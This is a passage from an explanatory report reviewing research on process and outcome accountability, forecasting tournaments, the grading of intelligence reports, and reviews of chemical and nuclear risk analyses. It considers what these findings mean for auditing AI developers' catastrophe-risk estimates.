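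Psychologists in Berlin and Basel compared process and outcome accountability. In Berlin, 144 people learned to estimate the toxicity of pictured bugs, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. These features were multiplied together to determine toxicity. Each participant judged 25 bugs ten times each and saw the correct answer after each judgment. They then judged 15 new bugs four times each without feedback.

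One group had to explain 20 of its 250 training judgments in writing, without knowing in advance which ones. Each explanation had to enable another person to reach the same estimate, and the closer that person came, the better the writer's chance of winning a €50 voucher. A second group only stated how much poison each feature contributed, to check whether putting a judgment into words was enough to change it. A third group did neither. All three groups earned money for accuracy.

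The experimenters expected that explaining would push people towards adding up features, which would make them less accurate in this task. Explaining did not reduce their accuracy. Both in training and with the new bugs, the data were between five and six times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did (a ratio called a Bayes factor). Most of the people who explained nothing seemed to rely on remembered bugs, and those who had to explain did not shift away from this strategy.

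The Basel experiment gave 110 people an additive version of the same task, the version in which explaining should have helped. It compared only people who had to justify their judgments with people who did not. The training data were about five times as likely if justification made no difference as if it improved accuracy, and the data from the new bugs were about eleven times as likely. A comparison that allowed justification to either improve or reduce accuracy during training was inconclusive.

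Explaining their judgments made people less confident but did not change their accuracy. In both experiments, they expected slightly larger errors on judgments they had just had to justify, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in Berlin. Lower confidence might still be useful in an overconfident risk team, but it would not show the team which estimates to revise.

Two raters graded a sample of the justifications without knowing who had written them. Their quality score, which combined the amount of relevant information with an overall rating of helpfulness, had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03 in Berlin and 0.16 in Basel, ignoring the sign). People who gave reasons more often were no more accurate. With only about 50 people writing justifications in each experiment, a modest relationship could have gone undetected. Writers commonly mentioned that the features had to be combined,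 but they explained how to calculate an answer in only about 10% of the justifications that gave reasons in Basel and 1% in Berlin. People may be able to make good judgments without being able to describe how they do it, in which case their descriptions are a poor guide to their judgment.

The experimenters suggest from these results that process accountability appeared beneficial in earlier work because outcome accountability had made the comparison group perform worse. An experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) fits this idea. Participants had to guess from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honours. They were given a simple rule, to guess "honours" if at least two of the grades were As, and told that it would be right 70% of the time. Participants who earned money for accuracy followed the rule less often than a control group and did worse. Someone who overrides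 the rule in a fifth of cases, without any insight into when it is wrong, will be right 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the time, rather than 70%.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also found no evidence that process accountability made people more accurate than no accountability. But Ashton (1992) found that people who had to justify their judgments in an additive task outperformed a control group. The evidence is mixed, and the Berlin and Basel experiments can't settle the question alone. Twenty explanations may have been too few to change participants' habits, and a reader they never saw may have put little pressure on them. Because everyone earned money for accuracy, even the control group was partly accountable for outcomes. A better test would compare process, outcome and no accountability in one experiment and require more frequent justification. Until then, the evidence that process accountability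 improves accuracy is weaker than the number of favourable comparisons suggests.

### When people know what the reviewer wants

Patil and colleagues also object that, in most of the experiments, participants in the process group did not know what their reviewer regarded as a good process. People who don't know this look for a method that almost anyone would accept, so they consider more evidence and the arguments on both sides. Participants in the outcome group, by contrast, often knew the standard, such as the predictions of a statistical model.

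There is usually less uncertainty in audited organisations, because they have rules and templates, and new employees soon learn which methods their superiors approve of. Patil and colleagues expect process accountability to encourage conformity there, even to bad methods. Suppose a developer's approved method estimates risk by multiplying the failure rate of its safeguards in testing by the expected number of attacks. An analyst may realise that attackers learn from each failed attempt, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. If the auditor will compare her report with the approved method, she has a reason to leave this out.

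Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, tested this concern with a prediction task in which people could err by following the prescribed rules too closely or by straying too far from them. Process accountability encouraged excessive conformity to the rules, and outcome accountability encouraged excessive deviation. In two further studies, group norms that focused people on themselves reduced the excessive conformity under process accountability, and norms that focused them on others reduced the excessive deviation under outcome accountability.

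These results support the objection, but conformity is harmful only if the rule is poor. When the rule was as good as the one about honours students, the people who stuck to it did best. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers conclude that the benefits of process accountability depend on the quality of the prescribed rules, how much of the outcome is unpredictable, and group norms. If nobody has a reliable method of estimating a risk, an audit that holds every developer to one template could make their errors more alike without making them smaller.

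People may also conform to the expectations of their own colleagues. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers in advertising agencies, points out that research departments favour quantitative methods while creative departments prefer empathy and personal judgment. Managers who have to justify themselves may rely more heavily on their own department's style, which can make it harder for a mixed group to agree. A risk team of engineers and lawyers might have the same problem if each wrote to satisfy colleagues in their own profession.

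Having to justify a choice can cause errors even when there are no rules to follow. Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006) found that people accountable for their process were prone to the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option changes the choice between two others. A shopper who can't decide between a cheap camera and a good one may choose the good one after seeing a third that is worse than the good one and costs more. The third camera gives no information about the cheap one, but it makes choosing the good one easier to justify.

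Most of these tasks were also stable. The formula for a phone's popularity never changed, so a method that worked in the first hour would have kept working. An approved method for assessing AI systems may become outdated as the systems change, and conforming to it then does more harm. The ten-month forecasting tournament of 2014–15 used real events, for which the best method was less obvious.

### Interviews, scores and respect

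The second criticism by Patil and colleagues is that experimenters showed the process group more respect than the outcome group. In most experiments, the process group expected an interview about how its members had reached their decisions, which suggests that the experimenter was interested in what they thought. The outcome group often expected only a score or a bonus. If people work harder for someone who takes them seriously, this respect may have produced some of the benefits that researchers credited to process accountability.

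Two experiments described as studies of process accountability may have created quite different situations, and small changes of wording could be enough to cause this. An experimenter can ask people to explain their conclusions or require them to, and can sound curious or accusatory. The questioner may be a teammate, a neutral expert or a rival. In 2011, Vieider and Tetlock were working on a meta-analysis of accountability studies that examined such signals.

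The phone experiments are open to this criticism, because only the process group expected an interview. In the third experiment, de Langhe asked participants how important the evaluation was to them, how much they wanted a good score and how well they had understood the instructions. He found no differences between the groups, which suggests that the process group did not do better merely because it cared more about its score. But he did not ask whether participants felt respected. In Berlin and Basel, where people wrote for an unseen reader instead of expecting a conversation, the benefit did not appear. Patil and colleagues would predict this, though those experiments differed from de Langhe's in other ways too.

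An audit of an AI developer would probably seem less friendly than a laboratory interview, since it is done partly because outsiders do not trust the company's own figures. Patil and colleagues cite research in which close monitoring that signalled distrust made people less creative and less trustworthy, and they would expect process accountability of that kind to do less good. A regulator could try to preserve the benefit by asking questions as a knowledgeable colleague would, but it also has to be willing to reject an answer.

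The experiment with professional regulators comes closer to this setting, although it did not compare process with outcome accountability. It adapted a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, giving regulators and students a case with conflicting and incomplete information under varying degrees of accountability. Accountability made the regulators take longer, recall the facts more accurately and avoid recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what they read last. The regulators also judged more accurately than the students, so experiments on students may exaggerate how much accountability helps trained people.

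These are real improvements in how people handle a file. However, *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* explains that researchers often fall back on such criteria because no one can confirm which answer is right in ambiguous cases. A regulator who remembers the evidence correctly is more likely to reach a sound conclusion, but the phone experiments show that more careful thought doesn't always lead to a more accurate answer.

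### Participants with no reason to shade their answers

Nobody in the phone and bug experiments gained from a low estimate, so the results are evidence about honest error and not about shading.

Many people have firm views about which kind of accountability prevents cheating. Patil and colleagues describe a 2013 field study by Tetlock and others in which American managers tended to want outcome accountability for people they distrusted, apparently because they thought results were harder to fake than compliance with a procedure. Liberal managers were more likely to favour it for companies that had to give minorities equal opportunities, while conservative managers were more likely to favour it for public school teachers.

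The managers then learned that people had cheated under outcome accountability too. When teachers had secretly adjusted test scores, most liberals blamed the system for driving them to it and now preferred process accountability, while most conservatives wanted stricter outcome accountability. When corporate managers had manipulated their figures on minority advancement, liberals and conservatives took the opposite positions. Their preferences depended on whom they trusted and are weak evidence of which system prevents cheating. A critic who distrusts AI developers may likewise dismiss process audits as too easy to fake.

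## A ten-month forecasting tournament that compared the two

Most laboratory experiments on accountability last a single session and use questions whose answers the experimenters already know. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared process and outcome accountability over ten months, using world events that had not happened yet. Forecasters judged on accuracy did better than those judged on their reasoning, the opposite of what much of the laboratory work would suggest. Tetlock and Mellers, who had already argued for giving intelligence analysts some outcome accountability, were on the research team.

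### Who took part and what they answered for

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a competition in which five research teams tried to forecast world events accurately. The accountability experiment ran inside one team during the competition's fourth year, from August 2014 to June 2015. Forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before 1 January 2015, or whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. For each question they answered, they gave a probability, could add written reasons, and could change their forecast until the question resolved.

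The 1,850 forecasters probably resembled professional analysts more than the students in most laboratory studies do. Nearly all had completed four years of higher education, 58% had postgraduate training, and 39% had competed the year before. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams. The effects of accountability did not differ significantly between individuals and teams, so the results below combine them.

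All the forecasters first took a 90-minute online course in forecasting guidelines. It taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, revise forecasts as news came in, use statistical models, review past mistakes, and consider who held power and which rules bound the institutions involved. The organisers then randomly assigned them to three groups.

| Group | What counted | Scores during the season |
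|---|---|---|
| Process | Quality of the forecasting process | A process score every month |
| Outcome | Accuracy | A Brier score whenever a question resolved, about three times a month |
| Hybrid | Both, with equal weight | Both |

The organisers rewarded the process group for using a set of guidelines well and told them that bad luck on a question would not hurt their scores. People in the outcome group knew the same guidelines but could ignore them, and were judged only on their results.

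### How the organisers scored good process

The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it was based on forecasters' behaviour. The organisers searched data from the three previous years for habits that correlated with accurate forecasting, and chose four to weight equally: how many forecasts a person made per question, how many links they included in their written reasons, how often they clicked on news stories on the platform, and how many comments they marked as "key", meaning especially useful. Forecasters on teams also earned points for activity such as longer forum posts. The organisers explained in general terms how they had arrived at this half of the score, but did not reveal which habits counted.

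The other half came from ratings by trained forecasters who were not competing with the people they rated. They graded key comments from 1 to 5 on how useful they were and how insightfully they applied the guidelines. The raters did not see the writer's name or the probability the writer had given. Each comment received about 11 ratings on average, and the organisers corrected for harsh and lenient raters. During the first three months, forecasters received examples of highly rated comments instead of their own ratings.

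This was a more carefully tested process score than most organisations could produce. It was also fairly loose, because the organisers urged forecasters to decide for themselves which guidelines suited a question.

### The accuracy of the three groups

For the main comparison, Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored that average every day a question was open. The last column of the table converts each Brier score into the probability that a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer on every yes-or-no question to get that score.

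| Group | Mean Brier score of the averaged forecasts | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 59% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 61% |
| Outcome | 0.28 | 63% |

The process group did significantly worse than both other groups. It trailed the outcome group by about 0.23 standard deviations, a modest difference.

A typical individual process forecaster scored 0.018 worse than a typical outcome forecaster, a smaller gap than the roughly 0.05 between the averaged forecasts. Hybrid forecasters did not differ detectably from outcome forecasters. The 0.018 gap was barely statistically significant. The model used to estimate it accounted for some questions being harder than others but not for the same person answering many of them, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. A second analysis avoided this problem by using one average score per person.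 Among forecasters who reported using the guidelines equally often, the process group scored about 0.1 standard deviations worse than the outcome group, a small but clear difference.

The gap may be larger for averages because process forecasters thought more alike. Averaging helps most when people disagree, because their errors partly cancel. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.32 and 0.08, which average 0.20, but their average forecast of 70% scores 0.18. If both had said 70%, averaging would have gained nothing. Similar thinking among process forecasters would fit the conformity that Patil, Tetlock and Mellers found in the laboratory, but this explanation is only a guess. Chang and colleagues did not test it, and the two analyses also differ in other ways.

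Process forecasters were also more likely to leave. Among those working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group. If mainly the less engaged forecasters left, the figures overstate how well the process group did.

### The gap grew with time

Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to work better at first, because guidelines protect people from common mistakes in an unfamiliar task. They thought outcome accountability would do better once forecasters had learned from experience. Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, as predicted.

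In the statistical model, the outcome group's lead in the accuracy of averaged forecasts also grew by about 0.04 Brier points between a question's opening and its close. It was much less certain that the lead grew from early to late questions.

The researchers repeated these comparisons with a simpler measure, the distance between the forecast and what happened, and the averaged forecasts clearly diverged over the season. But this measure favors extreme forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will be off by 0.42 on average (counting one of the two options), while one who says 100% will be off by only 0.30. The outcome group could have extended its lead just by making more extreme forecasts. The Brier score does not have this fault, so the individual Brier scores are better evidence that outcome forecasters were learning.

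Even these results don't prove that feedback caused the improvement. Process forecasters might have lost interest over the months, for example. Learning is still the most natural explanation, since the outcome group received a new accuracy score about every ten days.

### The weak comparison with no accountability

The tournament seems at first to answer a question the previous section left open, whether process accountability improves on no accountability at all. The averaged forecasts of a group with no accountability had a mean Brier score of 0.41, far worse than those of any of the three accountable groups.

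The unaccountable forecasters, however, came from a different pool. The organisers recruited them through media coverage of earlier tournaments, set fewer entry requirements and put them on a separate platform. An outcome-accountable group on that platform scored 0.28. Chang and colleagues say at one point that forecasters were randomly assigned to these two groups, but they warn in their results that the unaccountable forecasters were not randomly assigned and that the groups were not well matched.

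The unaccountable forecasters also had no training or feedback. Training probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because in the main experiment an untrained outcome group scored 0.27, about the same as the trained one. Feedback might explain a lot, because people who never find out how their forecasts turned out have little chance to improve, whether or not they are held accountable.

Chang and colleagues conclude from these figures that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did. Their comparison uses a baseline from one pool of people and the process group's score from another, and the separate platform had no process group. The tournament therefore offers very little evidence on whether a process audit is better than nothing.

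### Good habits and the reward for them

When forecasters submitted a prediction, they could tick which of the ten guidelines they had used. In all three groups, those who ticked more guidelines were more accurate. Yet the process group produced the least accurate forecasts, even though it had the strongest incentive to apply the guidelines and applied them more diligently than the outcome group.

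These findings are compatible if people with good habits also tend to have good judgment, but rewarding the habits does little to improve judgment. A curious forecaster opens many news stories because she wants to know what is going on, but someone who suspects that clicks earn points can open them without reading. Earlier experiments had found that the training improved accuracy, but it is unclear how much the guidelines themselves helped that year, because the outcome group did well without the course.

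Each extra guideline per comment was associated with an improvement of about 0.04 standard deviations. At that rate, a process forecaster would have needed to use about two and a half more guidelines per comment than an outcome forecaster to close the gap between the groups, but the average comment used 1.6 guidelines in total.

The ratings may have been part of the problem. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the tournament's ratings with forecast accuracy. The correlation was only 0.07 for individual forecasts, and 0.40 when they averaged each forecaster's ratings and accuracy scores over at least ten questions. Chance lowers the first figure, because even an excellent forecast of 10% will look bad one time in ten. But raters also gave higher marks to longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to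 accuracy. A process forecaster could therefore improve half of her score by writing more.

Reported good practice was a weak sign of accuracy among forecasters under the same rules, even in the group rewarded for good process. An auditor might reasonably use a checklist of such practices as one clue when comparing two risk teams. Forecasters in the process group had some reason to tick boxes falsely, because they did not know which habits counted towards their process score, although the ticks themselves did not count. But they could hope only for a better score, and a developer whose next release depended on the checklist would have a much stronger reason to do so.

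The tournament's results are discouraging for anyone hoping to get better estimates by rewarding good practice. Of the process and outcome groups, the one that followed the guidelines more diligently was the less accurate.

### Reasons that persuade

The process group's comments helped other people the most. After reading a comment, raters could revise their own forecast on the same question and credit the comment for the change. They did so after 10.6% of readings for comments from the process group, 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of all revisions made the rater's forecast more accurate, and the average improvement per revision was the same for all three groups' comments.

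A thousand readings of the process group's comments would thus lead to 106 revisions, compared with 82 for the outcome group's. The revisions were about equally useful, so readers as a whole learned more from the process group. If this carries over to risk reports, a regulator may learn more from a developer that expects its reasoning to be examined, even if the developer's estimate is no better. The hybrid group's comments were nearly as persuasive as the process group's, and its forecasts were nearly as accurate as the outcome group's.

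But the group whose explanations persuaded the most people also made the least accurate forecasts. Much of its advantage in the ratings came from writing longer comments that used more of the guidelines. Chang and colleagues warn that people may misjudge how much they are learning from one another's explanations.

The readers were also well protected from being misled, because they had made their own forecasts before reading and the writers had no reason to deceive them. If a developer believed its risk was 1% but argued for 0.01%, more persuasive writing would move readers further from the developer's honest estimate.

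### From world events to catastrophes

The tournament was in some ways an easier test of process accountability than auditing catastrophe estimates would be. Its organisers had three years of resolved questions, so they could choose habits that had predicted accuracy. Nobody has a similar record of catastrophes, so an auditor has to borrow criteria from ordinary forecasting or rely on expert opinion about what good analysis looks like. Borrowed criteria may not fit. Frequently reading the news helps someone predict whether Ebola will reach a European country, but it is not obvious that it helps anyone estimate the chance that people lose control of an AI system. The tournament's process score did not produce the most accurate forecasts even with this much evidence behind it, so a score chosen without such evidence deserves less confidence.

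The process group also learned how its questions resolved. Its members did not get a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores until after the season, but they could see when they had given 80% to something that never happened. Like the students in the phone experiments, they had feedback that analysts of catastrophic risk would lack, so their score of 0.33 may overstate how well process accountability would work for those analysts.

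However, the gap between the two groups grew during the tournament, and outcome accountability seems to have won because forecasters received frequent scores and learned from them. The researchers say that more than 130 clearly resolvable questions and rapid feedback may have made learning unusually easy, and they consider their results most relevant to events a year or two ahead. An analyst of catastrophic risk gets no such scores, and so remains in the position of forecasters early in the tournament, when the two groups were about equally accurate. The tournament is therefore weak evidence against process accountability for these estimates. It isn't evidence in favour either, because equal early accuracy does not show that process accountability was helping.

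Chang and colleagues had only one chance to design each system, so a better version of process accountability might also have done better. They suggest that process forecasters might have improved with detailed comments on how they applied each guideline. Instead, these forecasters received a monthly number, a letter explaining it and the same examples as everyone else. An auditor who spends weeks with one risk team can ask why it left out a route to catastrophe and later check whether the answer changed the estimate. But an audit that demanded strict compliance with a template would leave analysts less freedom than these forecasters had, and the laboratory work suggests that the analysts would conform more.

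The tournament provides almost no evidence about deliberate shading, because no forecaster gained from a low number. There was one small sign that a process score can encourage empty comments. The number of key comments counted towards the score, and the organisers had to exclude those that contained only text from a pull-down menu. A single forecaster had written about 60% of these. Keeping the scored habits secret helped to protect against such behaviour, but a regulator would find that hard to copy, because companies usually expect to know the rules for holding back their products.

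## Whether reviewers can tell a sound risk analysis from a weak one

The tournament's organisers could average about 11 ratings for each comment, but an AI developer's risk analysis may get a single review from a small team. The grade from that review is worth relying on only if reviewers agree with each other (inter-rater reliability) and higher grades go with greater accuracy (predictive validity).

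Reviewers can agree with each other and still fail to tell a sound risk analysis from a weak one, as the invented grades below show. Two reviewers mark the methods of four risk teams out of 10. Each team has also answered the same 50 short-term questions, and the correct answers are now known.

| Team | Length of its analysis | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 pages | 9 | 9 | 0.40 |
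| Q | 45 pages | 8 | 7 | 0.20 |
| R | 20 pages | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| S | 10 pages | 3 | 4 | 0.40 |

The reviewers' grades never differ by more than a point, so they are reliable. But P and S received the highest and lowest grades even though they are equally inaccurate, and the correlation between grades and accuracy is zero. Both reviewers seem to be grading on length. Adding reviewers with the same preference would make the average grade more reliable but no more valid.

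Reliability still matters because it limits validity. If reviewers disagree, much of a grade depends on who read the analysis, and that can't predict accuracy. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a grade with a reliability of 0.36 could correlate with accuracy at 0.6 at most, even if it measured the right thing.

### Grading intelligence reports

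In 2007, the US Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysts. According to *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024), the Director's office grades a sample of each agency's reports on every standard, using a four-point scale, and sends its findings to Congress.

Bishop reports that evaluators who apply the standards have found steady improvement in analysis. This is good evidence that analysts have learned to meet the standards, but it doesn't show whether intelligence got better. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, point out that the directive relies on three assumptions: that evaluators apply the standards consistently, that high marks go to good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. They tested the first two and left the third for later.

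The researchers used reports on made-up intelligence problems, each of which came with all the information needed to solve it. In their first experiment, 41 postgraduate students marked 27 reports after studying the marking scheme alone for half an hour. Three students marked each report, and the reliability of their combined marks was only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on marks for a practice report, and reliability rose to 0.61. The correlation between the students' marks and those of experts who knew the problems well also rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

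The improvement is uncertain, though it looks impressive for 45 minutes of practice. The figure of 0.61 comes from ten reports and has a 95% confidence interval from below zero to 0.89. The experimenters had also picked the reports that caused the most disagreement the first time, and some of that disagreement would probably have disappeared in a second round even without practice. Students who practised together then marked the same report, so they may have shared a reading of the standards that another group would not have reached.

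A larger experiment gives firmer evidence on how many raters a reliable grade needs. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people grade the same 64 reports over four days, beginning with two hours of training. All 15 had experience marking essays and research training in the humanities.

| Raters whose marks are averaged | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
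| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Averaging several raters' marks makes them more reliable because the raters' quirks partly cancel out. Roughly 37% of the variation in one rater's marks reflected real differences between reports, and the other 63% came from the raters. Averaging three raters divides the raters' part by three, from 63 to 21, so the share due to the reports rises to 37/(37 + 21), or 0.64, close to the measured 0.61. Marcoci and colleagues advise using at least three raters and being more cautious with real intelligence problems, which are harder to assess. The Director's office already has two evaluators grade each report independently and then discuss their marks, after which a third evaluator checks the result.

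Reliability depended on the choice of criteria as well as the number of raters. Dropping the standard on visual information raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost the same gain as doubling the number of raters.

For the accuracy standard, raters marked whether a report's judgments were unclear, conditional or unconditional, and gave unconditional judgments the highest marks. The standard therefore doesn't measure whether the judgments are accurate. A developer who wrote "the risk is 0.01%" could outscore one who wrote "the risk is 0.01% if the safeguards work as well in use as in testing". Marks on this standard also correlated only weakly with marks on the others (0.19).

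The raters complained that the scheme rewarded box-ticking, such as including headings, and that a report could score highly without answering the question. An analyst who explained a probability badly could lose more marks than one who gave no explanation. Marcoci and colleagues worry that this would lead analysts to play safe, as Prat's model predicts experts will do when their reviewers never learn the result.

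Some of the methods the directive encourages also lack evidence that they work. It asks analysts to use techniques that expose and reduce bias, such as the structured exercises in a US government handbook. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman cite a review of 12 of these exercises. The review found credible research on only three and consistent evidence of success for one. A grader who gives credit for using such an exercise usually can't know whether it helped.

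Graders also can't mark an analysis down for omitting a doubt they don't know about. The directive grew partly out of a mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which relied heavily on an informant known as Curve Ball. The only US intelligence official who had met him warned the CIA about his credibility. A CIA manager replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curve Ball had said, and that the people in charge probably didn't care whether Curve Ball knew what he was talking about. Someone grading the estimate's description of its sources would have needed to see that exchange to know what was wrong.

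### What written reasons reveal about accuracy

The experiments on Directive 203 never compared grades with accuracy. Forecasting tournaments allow that comparison, because thousands of people explain their forecasts in writing and the outcomes later become known. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to look for two habits in forecasters' explanations.

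One habit was using comparison classes, meaning similar past cases. Asked whether North Korea would launch a missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017, which at least suggests how often such launches happen. The other habit was dialectical complexity, which means weighing opposing arguments.

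Using comparison classes and dialectical complexity both predicted forecasters' accuracy, though weakly. Among 485 paid online workers, average scores for the two habits correlated with accuracy at 0.18 and 0.20, compared with 0.12 for the length of explanations. In the earlier four-year tournament that included the accountability experiment, the correlations for the two habits were 0.32 and 0.28. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.32 means that the higher-scoring of two random forecasters is also the more accurate about 60% of the time.

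People's written explanations predicted their accuracy better than their own reports of what they had done. In the tournament's last season, ticking the box for comparison classes had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's analysis of the explanations. This is a reason for auditors to read the risk analysis instead of relying on a signed checklist.

Readability can mislead a reviewer. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared over 12,000 explanations by the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters in its data. The best forecasters wrote longer explanations that were harder to read, so a reviewer who prefers short, plain reports might have favoured the worse group. The tournament's raters favoured longer explanations, which is no safer.

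Language models can score explanations for many more habits at once. Karvetski and colleagues (2026) listed 60 features of reasoning, such as using past data or oversimplifying a complex situation, and predicted how most of them would relate to accuracy. A language model scored 55,463 explanations on every feature, and a statistical model combined each explanation's scores into one number. The table compares this number with the results of older text-analysis software on the full data, and with human ratings on the smaller sample that people had rated.

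| Guide to accuracy | Correlation for single forecasts | Correlation for forecasters | Chance of picking the better of two forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Full data* | | | |
| Language-model score | 0.19 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Older text-analysis software | 0.06 | 0.39 | 63% |
| *Sample with human ratings* | | | |
| Language-model score | 0.23 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 | 63% |

The last column again assumes bell curves, and it applies to forecasters whose scores are averages over at least ten questions. With single forecasts, even using the language-model score on the full data would identify the better of two only about 56% of the time. A catastrophe estimate is a single forecast, so an auditor who grades only that analysis should expect accuracy closer to 56%. The auditor would need to read many analyses by the same team to get nearer to 67%.

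The language-model score worked almost as well on a separate set of forecasts made after the model's training data ended, so the model had not simply remembered the answers. The score was better at flagging weak forecasters than at finding the best ones. This fits common experience of marking, where it is easy to fail an explanation that ignores the question but can be hard to rank two competent ones. For forecasters with a track record, accuracy in the previous year was a better guide to skill than anything in their writing.

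These correlations come from people who mostly had no reason to write for a grader, and they may not hold for people who do. In the tournament's last season, trained forecasters working alone averaged 62 words per explanation if they were accountable for their process and 46 if they were not, but the accountable forecasters were no more accurate. On teams the averages were 73 and 54, again with no gain in accuracy. After adjusting for length, process accountability raised the measure of comparison classes about as much as working in a team did, but working in a team came with a much larger gain in accuracy. An AI developer could also ask a language model to add comparison classes and counterarguments to a finished report, which would raise its score without anyone reconsidering the estimate.

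Most tournament explanations were also only a few dozen words long. A full risk analysis gives a reviewer much more to check, including data, calculations and assumptions. Engineers have been writing and reviewing such analyses for decades.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Engineers who estimate the risk of a chemical plant list the ways it could fail, estimate how often each failure will happen, and work out how far gas or fire would spread. If their methods determined the answer, competent teams analysing the same plant would get similar estimates. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, helped organise exercises that tested this.

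An early exercise used an ammonia plant with a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank and a pipeline to pressurised storage. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, one participant, the consultancy Technica, planned to analyse the plant twice with the same software, once quickly with the default settings and once in detail with more of the data prepared by hand. The two analyses could produce different risk figures even if a reviewer found nothing wrong with either.

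In the later ASSURANCE project, seven teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage facility. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The teams' estimates of how often the same accidents would happen differed greatly, for some accidents by orders of magnitude. They also disagreed about the consequences. The organisers broke the analyses into small parts and traced the differences to the teams' assumptions, data and methods of calculation.

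Differences between risk estimates can decide whether a plant is allowed to operate. Suppose a regulator accepts a yearly risk of up to one in a million for people living nearby. One team estimates the risk at three in ten million, and another at three in a hundred thousand, which is a hundred times higher. The plant meets the limit only on the first estimate. An auditor who checks only whether each team used an accepted method may approve both analyses.

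The teams that estimated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents mattered most, even though their frequency estimates differed. Teams that ranked accidents by consequences alone could reach completely different conclusions. If this holds for AI, a developer's ranking of its risks may deserve more trust than its estimate of the total risk. A regulator could use the ranking to decide which safeguards to demand first, but not to decide whether the total risk was low enough for a release.

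The large disagreement between the teams shows that at least some of their estimates were badly wrong. It doesn't show which team was right, and the plant had too few accidents to check the estimated frequencies. Agreement wouldn't have proved the teams right either, since they might all have taken a failure rate from the same faulty handbook. Analysts of AI catastrophes have far less data than the chemical engineers had, so it would be surprising if accepted methods produced a narrower range of estimates for them.

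### How engineers check their own methods

Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, reviewed how engineers try to validate analyses like these. Engineers can compare the analysis with operating experience at similar plants, have another team analyse the same plant, or ask experts to review the work. Only operating experience tests the estimate against events, and it provides too little data when accidents are rare. A second analysis shows whether the teams disagree, as they did in the ammonia exercises, and a review shows what the experts object to.

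Goerlandt and colleagues note that research on the validity of these analyses is scarce, given how many industries use them for design and licensing. *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011) finds that risk assessments do not in general meet the criteria of reliability and validity, though they can under certain conditions, depending on their purpose. For instance, an assessment that compares two designs of a safety valve can meet a lower standard than one that has to state how many people the plant will kill.

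Defenders of quantitative risk analysis often say that critics are describing bad analyses. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) argue that this defence only helps if reviewers can tell good analyses from bad, a task they call a black art. To help reviewers, they collected flaws described in the research literature and in a set of real peer reviews, and arranged them in a scheme for judging how mature an analysis is. A reviewer can use the scheme to check for known flaws one by one.

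A list of this kind should make reviews more consistent and less dependent on what one expert remembers. However, it is drawn from the literature and the peer reviews, so it includes only flaws that somebody has already noticed and will miss a mistake that the whole profession makes. This is a bigger worry for AI systems than for ammonia tanks, because reviewers have had less time to learn how analyses of AI go wrong.

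### What the Lewis committee found without an accident

The review of the US Reactor Safety Study is a strong example of what expert review can achieve. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of a major accident at a nuclear power plant. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed to calculate the probabilities of a huge number of chains of component failures and add them up. The 1975 study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary presented nuclear power as very safe compared with other hazards.

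After letters from Congressman Morris Udall, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the regulation of reactors, asked an outside group to examine the study. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, and its seven members worked from July 1977 to September 1978. In their report, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, they praised the general method and recommended that the NRC use it more. But they objected to the study's data, its statistics and how it carried uncertainties through the calculation. They also found the study hard to follow, its summary misleading and its earlier peer review defective.

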